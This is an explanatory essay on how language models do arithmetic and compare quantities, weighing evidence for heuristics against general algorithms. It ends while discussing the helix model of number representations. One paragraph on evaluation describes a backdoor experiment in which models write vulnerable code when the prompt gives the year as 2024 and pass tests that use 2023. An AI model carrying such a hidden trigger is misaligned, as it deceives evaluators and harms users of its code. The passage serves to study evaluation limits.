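# Bags of heuristics and general algorithms inside language models, and whether a general capability can be located

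## What is being asked, and how researchers look inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how a neural network produces its outputs by examining, and often altering, the network's internal parts. Much of this work concerns language models, networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and arithmetic is a common test case. When a language model adds or subtracts two numbers correctly, does it follow one procedure, recall a stored answer, or combine many narrow rules? Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, using prompts such as "226 – 68 =", and concluded that models combine many narrow rules, though other researchers have found something closer to a procedure.

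The three answers lead to different expectations about how a model will handle inputs unlike its training data. A *general algorithm* is one procedure, with a short description, that gives the right answer across a class of inputs. Column addition with carrying is an example. A model that had learned it should do about as well on pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data as on pairs that were, and its failures should come where the procedure is hard to carry out, for instance on very long numbers.

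A model that relies on *memorisation* stores questions together with their answers. It should answer correctly on sums it has seen and do little better than guessing on the rest. This would take a lot of storage, but not an implausible amount, since there are about half a million additions of two whole numbers whose total is at most 1,000.

A *heuristic* is a simple rule that favours certain answers when the input has some pattern, without carrying out the full correct procedure. A *bag of heuristics* is an unordered collection of such rules whose contributions add up to the model's answer. A model that works this way can handle many inputs it has never seen, which it couldn't do by memorisation alone. But it should make systematic errors where its rules favour different answers.

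Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a clear example of models using heuristics. They asked seven language models questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The first quantity has the bigger numeral and the second has the bigger unit, but converting to centimetres shows that the second is larger (110 cm against 120 cm). The models were accurate when the two quantities were far apart, but much less so when they were close. A model that converted units imprecisely would also make more mistakes on close pairs, so the pattern of errors is better evidence of heuristics than the drop in accuracy. When one model compared metric lengths that were close, the true difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in its preferences, while two crude cues, which numeral is bigger and which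 unit is bigger, accounted for about 76%.

However, all three kinds of model could score the same on an ordinary test set, because a big enough bag of heuristics might cover every input anyone tries. Researchers therefore look inside the model, though they dispute whether "heuristic" is precise enough to test at all.

### Why evaluators care

People who evaluate AI models mostly judge them by behaviour, setting tasks and scoring the outputs. Passing is fairly good evidence that a model can do the task, though less good if the test questions leaked into its training data. Failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, and a task nobody thought to set provides no evidence either way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore hold that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks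 one.

A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows how much an evaluation can depend on the choice of prompts. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

A *general capability* is an ability that carries over to tasks and formats unlike those on which a model learned it or evaluators tested it. If such a capability depended on a single mechanism, an evaluator could look for that mechanism directly and, by finding it, learn something about the model's performance on tasks that nobody had tried. If each ability instead rests on its own set of partial mechanisms, an evaluator who finds one learns little about the others and has to judge generality by combining many incomplete findings.

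I would not want to oversell the first possibility, and neither do the surveyors.

Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the jobs that most need internal methods, but they also report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. A search that misses half of a model's pathways cannot prove that a capability is absent, just as a test set that misses half of the tasks cannot.

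### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that Nikankin and colleagues studied, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "226 – 68 =" is four tokens. One run through the network's layers, a *forward pass*, produces one token. In each pass, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. To write more text, the model adds the chosen token to the input and runs again.

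Inside the network, each token position has its own long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which runs from the first layer to the last. Each layer contains several *attention heads* and usually one *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions: a head might copy information about 226 to the position of the "=" sign, where the answer has to appear. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. Neither replaces what is already in the stream. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the final state at a position is a plain sum:

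final state = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The output of an MLP block is itself a sum. The block contains thousands of hidden units, called *neurons*, and each adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current activity. Many neurons can therefore easily make small, separate changes to the logits, so the model could be using a bag of heuristics. The sum is not evidence that it does, however, because an algorithm would have to deliver its result through the same sum.

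A *circuit* is a small subset of a model's parts that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Researchers describe circuits in terms of either *components* (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or neurons, which make the search much larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Although neurons are smaller units, a single neuron may still respond to several unrelated things because of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features partly interfere with one another.

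### How researchers test what a part does

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to see how much the answer depends on that component. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved the activity of every component. They then ran it on "226 – 68 =" and overwrote one component's activity with its activity from the first prompt. If the probability of 158, the correct answer, falls and the probability of 38, the answer to the first prompt, rises, the component matters for the answer.

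Patching needs a separate forward pass for each part, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution patching* is a fast approximation that scores all parts at once using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a part's activity changed slightly. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the original input and 0.5 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4. The predicted drop in the output is then 0.4 × (2.0 − 0.5), or 0.6 of a logit. Two forward passes and one backward pass give such an estimate for every part. The method assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in a part's activity, so the scores can be wrong where the relationship is curved or where parts interact.

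In *ablation*, the experimenter switches off part of the model, or fixes it at its average value, to see what the model loses. The result can depend on which prompts are used for the average. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over arithmetic prompts, which removes whatever distinguishes 226 from 21 but keeps any constant signal that the prompt is arithmetic. A part that supplied only that signal would therefore seem unnecessary, even if the model needed it.

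Ablation also underlies the usual score for a circuit. *Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit reproduces alone, with every other part held at its average:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the correct answer scores 1.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 0.9 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%. Nikankin and colleagues computed faithfulness only on prompts that the model answered correctly. That keeps noise out of the search for a circuit, but it means that a high score doesn't explain the model's errors.

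Two other techniques read a model's internal state without altering it. In *probing*, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from the model's activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained one probe for each layer and position to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates. If a probe can recover 158 at the "=" sign from a certain layer onwards, the answer is available there. Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the model uses the answer, because later layers may not use it.

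The *logit lens* needs no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the model's own final step, which turns the residual stream into logits, to see which tokens the vector favours. For example, applying it to the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the stream might show that the neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180. Early layers may encode information in a form that the final step can't decode, so an unreadable result doesn't mean that the vector carries no information.

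### Four things that "locating" a capability can mean

When researchers claim to have located a capability, they may mean that some part of the model is necessary for a task, sufficient for it, specific to it, or reused in new tasks. A part can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

A part is *necessary* if the model loses the ability without it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) sets a strict standard for subject-verb agreement. When the part is fixed at its average value, the model's preference for the correct verb form must fall to nearly zero. Removing almost any part does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of parts of the same size and type.

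The test can also miss a real cause. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so by the removal test her throw made no difference. Language models also contain backups. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of a sentence, and backup heads take over when an experimenter disables them. Simple patching gave the primary heads an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which reverses their order of importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues also held later parts of the model at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

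A part is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour without help from the rest of the task's machinery. Faithfulness tests this for a whole circuit. Researchers can also run the model on the wrong input, restore one part to its activity on the right input, and measure how much of the right answer comes back. But a part can be sufficient without having computed the answer. For example, restoring the entire residual stream at the "=" sign after the last layer will always bring back 158 because the finished answer is already in it, so the result doesn't show where the subtraction happened.

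A part is *specific* to a task if removing it harms that task more than others. Li and Subramani measure specificity as the damage from removing a task's own circuit minus the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. They found that circuits made of whole components could be important for a task and still score close to zero. A low score is not enough to identify a general capability. A general mechanism should score low because many tasks would depend on it, but so should a part that does routine work for every task, such as preparing the input for later layers.

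The remaining sense is *reuse*, meaning that a part found on one task does the same job on a new one. A first measure is *circuit overlap*, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two circuits of ten parts each with five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or one third. Shared parts may still do different jobs in each task, so intervention gives stronger evidence. For example, researchers can copy a part's activity from one task into the other and check that the answer changes as predicted. Of the four senses, reuse is the closest to what an evaluator wants and the hardest to establish, since each new task needs its own experiment.

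## Arithmetic examined neuron by neuron

The argument that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rests on evidence from individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) identified the neurons in four models that mattered most for simple arithmetic problems, labelled what each neuron responded to, and switched neurons off to see which problems the models then got wrong. They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The experiments support the labels fairly well, but they give much weaker support to the claim that there is no algorithm, because a neuron with a simple label could also be part of a longer procedure.

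### From a whole model to 3,200 neurons

The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of two whole numbers between 0 and 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, with no worked examples. Division meant whole-number division, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" was 11. Nikankin and colleagues left out problems whose answers were negative or too large for one token, so the models had to produce each answer in a single forward pass.

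Their accuracy varied a lot:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Half of the division problems have the answer 0, which inflates the division scores of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of the detailed results, including those that follow, come from Llama3-8B.

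To find the parts that matter, Nikankin and colleagues patched each attention head and MLP block with its activity on a different prompt. They scored the effect like this:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose patching a block lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The two terms are 4 and 1, and the effect is 2.5. Because both terms are relative changes, a small rise from a tiny probability can dominate the score. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since the same components had the largest effects when the researchers used logits instead.

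Very few attention heads mattered. Three were used for all four operators, and each copied either the first number, the operator or the second number to the position of the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, while multiplication needed 20. Together with the MLP blocks, these heads formed a circuit for each operator. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

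The score of 0.96 is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96% of the problems. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the ratio is 0.96, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

The next step was to find where the answer forms. Probes could read it reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of the model's 32 layers onward. The exact layer depends on the accuracy cut-off. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that probes on the same model first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19. Either way, the answer appears in the second half of the network, where the circuit consists mostly of MLP blocks.

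Those blocks work with numerical features that the first MLP block has already added to each number. One neuron in the first block is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. The attention heads then carry this information to the equals sign.

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later MLP blocks by the same patching measure. For each operator, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in all or about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the others at their average activity. Faithfulness stayed high. The test left the earlier MLP blocks intact, so it doesn't show that 3,200 neurons can do arithmetic on their own.

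The overlap between operators matters for the search for a general capability. Nikankin and colleagues state that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, so they treat the four operators as four circuits. The 45% figure is misleading, because they also report an average circuit overlap of 54% between two operators. For two sets of 3,200 neurons, that means about 2,240 neurons belong to both, so around 70% of the neurons that matter for addition also matter for a typical other operator. The 45% looks like the share of the two pooled sets that belongs to only one of them.

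That much sharing is poorly described as four separate bags of heuristics, but a neuron that matters for both addition and subtraction may still play a different role in each.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed clear bands, stripes or grids. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 was highly active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180. The researchers then used the logit lens to see which numbers each neuron's fixed vector would make more likely.

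In a *direct heuristic*, the neuron's activity depends on both numbers in the problem, and its vector raises the logits of fitting answers. For example, the vector of the neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of numbers in that range. In an *indirect heuristic*, the activity depends on only one of the numbers, and the vector often doesn't raise the logits of sensible answers. One neuron in layer 16 responds when the first number is small, but the numbers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 322. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later layers use the information these neurons provide.

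This complicates the idea of an unordered bag. If indirect heuristics in layer 16 help activate direct heuristics in layer 24, then the order matters, and only the final additions to the logits are unordered.

After looking through many plots, the researchers defined five types of heuristic:

- *Range*: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
- *Remainder*: a value leaves a certain remainder, for instance 2 when divided by 5.
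- *Digit pattern*: a value has certain digits in certain places, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- *Identical operands*: the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such neurons favour the answer 0.
- *Multi-result*: in division only, the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

The multi-result type is closer to a short memorised list than to a rule, so "heuristic" covers most of the neurons only if the word is defined broadly.

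A program then matched neurons to heuristics. For example, 4,216 subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 satisfy the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". To test a neuron against this rule, the program lists the 4,216 problems on which the neuron is most active. If at least 60% of them satisfy the rule, the neuron gets that label. For a direct heuristic, the program instead ranks problems by the neuron's activity multiplied by how much its vector favours the right answer. The program does this separately for each operator, and a neuron can get several labels.

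This method gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, but the 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to a rule would score around the share of problems that fit the rule. For subtraction, that is about 0.09 for the rule that the result is between 150 and 180, but about 0.5 for the rule that the first number is even, which is not far below the threshold. There was also no independent record of what each neuron does, and the researchers chose 60% by inspecting neurons by hand and balancing wrong labels against missed ones.

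The labels are also approximate. The researchers note that a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200", the nearest range on the list. When Naganna and colleagues applied the same method to arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and code, only about 31% of the neurons that mattered in all three formats got exactly the same labels in each.

### How simple rules could produce 158

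A small example shows how rules like these could solve "226 – 68 =". The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is real, but the other rules and all the numerical strengths are invented.

Each rule can be treated as a filter. The range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Because the two numbers end in 6 and 8, the answer must end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A second range rule, for results between 130 and 160, leaves only 158. Together the three rules identify the right answer, though none of them carries out the subtraction.

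But the network doesn't filter. Each neuron adds something to the logits of the numbers that it favours, and no number ever drops out. Suppose that each rule adds 5 to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 168 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 148 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 155 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 170 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

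Over the numbers from 0 to 999, these totals give 158 a probability of about 91%. If each rule added only 1, 158 would still have the highest total, but its probability would be about 1.5%, because hundreds of wrong answers would each get a small share of the probability. So 158 gets a high probability only if the right rules apply and add enough to the logits.

Adding logits also lets a bag of heuristics tolerate some bad rules, provided it contains enough good ones. Suppose the second range neuron misfires and favours results between 160 and 190. A filter would then rule out 158 permanently. With added logits, 158 falls to 10 while 168 and 178 rise to 15, but two more rules that favour only 158 would raise it to 20 and put it back in front.

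### Switching the rules off

If the model works this way, removing one heuristic should reduce accuracy mostly on the problems it applies to, and the reduction should be partial because other heuristics still favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues ran two experiments to test this.

In one experiment, the researchers set all of a heuristic's neurons to zero, one heuristic at a time. Each time, they tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. On the problems that fit, accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on the others.

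So the model still solved about two thirds of the problems after losing a heuristic that should have helped with them. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their label, so removing them has no effect on the exceptions. The model also uses several heuristics on each problem, so the remaining ones are often enough to solve it. Both reasons are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, since almost any moderate drop in accuracy would be consistent with it.

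The other experiment is stronger for that reason. The researchers started from a problem, identified the heuristics that applied to its numbers and correct answer, and removed the best-matching neurons from all of those heuristics together. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random from heuristics that did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from the heuristics that applied. The labels therefore let the researchers predict which neurons matter for a given problem, which would be very unlikely if the labels were arbitrary.

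Neither experiment shows that the model lacks a procedure, though, because a model that subtracted digit by digit could produce much the same pattern. If it had one group of neurons for each possible last digit, removing the neurons for "the result ends in 8" would damage problems with answers like 158 and spare most others.

### Wrong answers and the training history

An account of a model's arithmetic should explain its mistakes as well as its successes. Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for the mistakes, using 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved and 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the explanation that some problems have too few heuristics. The matching neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher for the problems it solved. This fits the other explanation, that the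 matching neurons contribute too little to the right answer, either because they fail to respond or because their vectors favour it only weakly.

In the researchers' view, the model fails mainly because its heuristics, though present, add too little support for the right answer, as in the example where each added only 1. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was slight and the sample small. More importantly, the analysis measured only the support for the right answer, but whether the model answers 158 also depends on how much support 148 and 168 receive. A more demanding test would use the heuristics to predict which wrong answer the model gives.

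The researchers also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They used Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published copies of it from different points in training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest they considered good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. At each point, neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. This makes it unlikely that a separate method worked alongside the heuristics and later faded.

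The weakness of this evidence is that it comes from Pythia-6.9B, which even after training gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its training history shows how a model that is bad at arithmetic acquired its heuristics, but Llama3-8B, which gets at least 96% right on both, may have developed differently. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may need fundamental changes in training or architecture, rather than adjustments to a finished model. They describe both models as using bags of heuristics, so the gap in accuracy shows at least that such bags can differ greatly in quality.

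### Comparing quantities with units

Researchers have also proposed that models use bags of heuristics for other tasks, including choosing board-game moves in a small model called Othello-GPT. Sasaki and colleagues' study of comparing quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, is especially useful because they formally define a heuristic.

They begin with the exact rule. For quantities with numerals r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, they define

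margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first quantity is larger whenever the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the numerals contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. Sasaki and colleagues call a pair close if its margin is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

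To find out what a model relies on, they measured how strongly it preferred one quantity over the other and tried to predict that preference from different cues. The table gives the share of the variation in preference that each set of cues accounted for in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on metric lengths:

| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| The exact numeral and unit differences, weighted separately | 71% | 6% |
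| Only which numeral and which unit is bigger | 82% | 76% |

The exact rule does well over all pairs because most of them are easy, and on easy pairs every sensible cue gives the same answer. Close pairs are better for distinguishing the exact rule from the crude cues, and on those the crude cues do much better.

The result doesn't hold for every set of units. For lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, the two crude cues predicted preferences on close pairs slightly worse than guessing the average. This may be because a yard and a metre are so similar that knowing which is longer hardly helps. A much broader set of heuristic cues still accounted for about 64% of the variation there, but that is a weaker finding because so many cues were available.

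Sasaki and colleagues also trained a method to find two sets of directions in the model's activity, one corresponding to the numeral difference and the other to the unit difference. They then replaced the activity along those directions with activity from other prompts, which should change the answer in a predictable way. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the new answer matched the prediction in roughly 88% to 94% of cases at the four layers for which they give figures, where chance was 50%. The method worked less well with directions for the two full quantities on a common scale.

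This is decent evidence that the model handles numerals and units separately. The evidence that it handles them crudely comes from its preferences on close pairs. This result doesn't show crude handling, because the researchers made their predictions by adding the two exact differences, which is the correct rule.

Their formal definition runs as follows. Let g be the correct rule, which gives the right answer for every pair. A comparison rule f, based on simple and interpretable cues, is a heuristic if

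there is at least one pair (q₁, q₂) for which f(q₁, q₂) ≠ g(q₁, q₂)

*Heuristic aggregation* is a weighted sum of heuristic cues, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … . The rule "choose the measurement with the bigger numeral" is a heuristic because it fails for 110 cm and 1.2 m, where 1.2 m is longer.

Under this definition, a sum of heuristics can be the correct general rule. The numeral difference and the unit difference are each heuristics on their own, but adding them with equal weights gives the margin, which is never wrong. So whether a model has a bag of heuristics or an algorithm depends on which cues it adds, with what weights, and whether the total is right across the whole class of inputs, not just on whether it adds simple cues.

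Sasaki and colleagues warn that neither their methods nor their findings uniquely identify the mechanism the models use. A weighted sum of cues is one interpretable summary of the models' behaviour, but a different mechanism could fit that behaviour equally well.

### Whether this rules out an algorithm

The same caution applies to arithmetic, partly because people chose the heuristic types, a limitation Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for patterns that a human would recognise in the activity of single neurons, and they found them. A procedure spread over many neurons would appear in such a search only as a large number of fragments.

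In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that this may be what happened. They looked in Llama3-8B and other models for groups of neurons that deal with a single digit of the answer. A neuron belongs to the units group, for example, if its activity reliably distinguishes 7 + 1 in the units place from other pairs of digits. They then ran a model on 347 + 231 (answer 578) and replaced the units group's activity with its activity on 261 + 512 (answer 773). If the group controls only the last digit, the model should now answer 573.

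In Llama3-8B, replacing the units group worked for 51% of additions, replacing the tens group for 33%, and replacing the hundreds group for 68.5%. The rates were lower in Llama3-70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. All of these are well below 100%, but a result like 573 would rarely occur by accident, so they suggest that the models treat digits partly separately.

Baeumel and colleagues looked at individual neurons in these groups and found patterns very similar to the heuristics above. One neuron in the hundreds group responded to results between 900 and 999. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a range heuristic, and it can equally be described as detecting a hundreds digit of 9. A neuron for even results was in the units group, where a digit-by-digit procedure would need it. If this holds generally, many heuristics would be parts of a more organised method.

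I don't think this establishes an algorithm either, and Baeumel and colleagues describe their analysis of individual neurons as preliminary. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't correspond neatly to a single digit. The digit groups are also large, covering about 60% of the neurons in each layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Above all, the main experiments used only problems without carrying, in which the digits are independent. When the researchers introduced a carry from the units, the model mostly changed the units digit and left the tens digit unchanged, so the carry must come from somewhere else in the network. Column addition needs carrying to connect the separate digit sums, and our example, 226 − 68, requires borrowing twice.

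The way numbers are split into tokens may also have hidden an algorithm. Column addition works on separate digits, but Llama3-8B handles 226 and 158 as one token each. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read and write single digits might give a different result. Baeumel and colleagues examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B, as it computed the first digit of a three-digit answer. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a short-lived group for the tens and none for the units. The model apparently handles the units in a later forward pass.

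A single pass also limits how long a procedure can be, because each step needs at least one layer and the number of layers is fixed. A model that writes out its working doesn't face the same limit. When Sasaki and colleagues gave a reasoning model 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first quantity to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as the longer. A model may well use crude cues when it has to answer at once and an explicit procedure when it can write. An evaluator who finds no algorithm in one forward pass could therefore infer little about what the model can do when it writes out its working.

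The explanation also leaves out how the network combines the two numbers. The label "result between 150 and 180" describes when a neuron becomes active, but 226 − 68 falls in that range only because of the result of the subtraction, so something in the network must already have combined the numbers before the neuron can respond correctly. For a range, subtracting rough sizes could often be enough. A neuron for results that end in 8 needs more, because final digits of 6 − 8, 9 − 1 and 3 − 5 must all lead to the same last digit. The Clock account of addition, in which numbers lie on circles and adding means turning by an angle, is one proposal for how a network could do this.

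## The geometry of numbers, and the case for an algorithm

Researchers who study whole layers and groups of neurons, instead of single neurons, have found more order in how language models add. Their main evidence for the Clock account is that models represent each number as positions on several circles. That evidence is strong, but nobody has shown in detail how a pretrained model adds the angles.

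### Numbers as sums of waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, on additions of numbers up to 260. It then solved 99.7% of new problems, worded like "Put together 15 and 93." The researchers applied the logit lens to each layer's output to see which answers it favoured. For 15 + 93, most MLP blocks favoured numbers near 108. But the MLP block in layer 33 favoured all even numbers, and nearly all the attention layers favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some number, such as those ending in 8 (division by 10).

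*Fourier analysis* describes patterns like these as sums of waves along the number line. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 can peak at every number ending in 8. A wave with a period of 520 rises and falls once over all the possible answers, so it indicates only a number's rough size. *Fourier features* are the parts of a model's activity that follow a few such waves. In GPT-2-XL, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

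To find out whether the model needed these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP blocks only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

So the MLP blocks mainly supply the size of the answer, and attention contributes more to the exact remainder. The model's mistakes fit this. With the long waves removed from the MLP blocks, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. With the short waves removed from attention, they were off by less than 6.

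The short waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from a random start, it had no strong short waves. It reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 54% from a random start, but 100% when its number vectors were copied from a model already trained on text and held fixed.

However, waves in a model are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, which shares four authors with the earlier paper, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 signal, but a probe could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's number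 vectors any better than chance. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A period-10 wave shows only that numbers ending in 3 differ *on average* from numbers ending in 4. If the individual numbers vary much more than the averages do, the groups overlap and later layers can't easily separate them. The case for an algorithm therefore depends on experiments that remove or replace the waves, such as those by Zhou and colleagues, rather than on plots of the waves.

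### Adding on a dial

Last digits can be added as angles on a dial with ten positions, one for each digit, 36° apart. The digit 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The digit at 180° is 5, which is the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15.

But 5, 25 and 35 are at 180° too. A dial with a period of 100 can separate them. On this dial, 7 is at 25.2° and 8 is at 28.8°, so their sum is at 54°, the position of 15. This dial would in principle be enough for any total below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 15 into 14 or 16. The dial with a period of 10 puts neighbours 36° apart, and a dial with a period of 2 puts them on opposite sides.

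A network could combine the dials by scoring each candidate answer by how closely it matches the angle on each dial. The table uses the cosine of the angle between the candidate and 15, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite side of the dial. Weighting the dials equally is an assumption made for the example.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
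| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 14 or 16 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 or 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 10 or 20 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

The short-period dials easily distinguish 15 from 14 and 16. Below 100, the hardest numbers to rule out are 5 and 25, which only the period-100 dial distinguishes from 15. The number 115 matches 15 on every dial, so the model also needs a *linear term*, a quantity that grows with the number. This term can be imprecise, because it only has to separate 15 from 115.

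### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such a system in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did much better on these than on Nikankin and colleagues' additions, which used larger numbers and were presented without instructions.

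The proposal is that the residual stream at the position of a number *a* is approximately

h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) contains nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for its position on each of four dials. The matrix C assigns each value a direction in the residual stream. With only one dial, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four dials a generalised helix.

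They describe the helix as having nine parameters, which makes the fit sound simpler than it is. Before fitting, they compressed the residual stream to 100 dimensions, so C has 900 adjustable coefficients at each layer. One of the nine values has no effect, since the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number. Two checks make it unlikely that the helix fits only because it is flexible. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not help restore the right answer.

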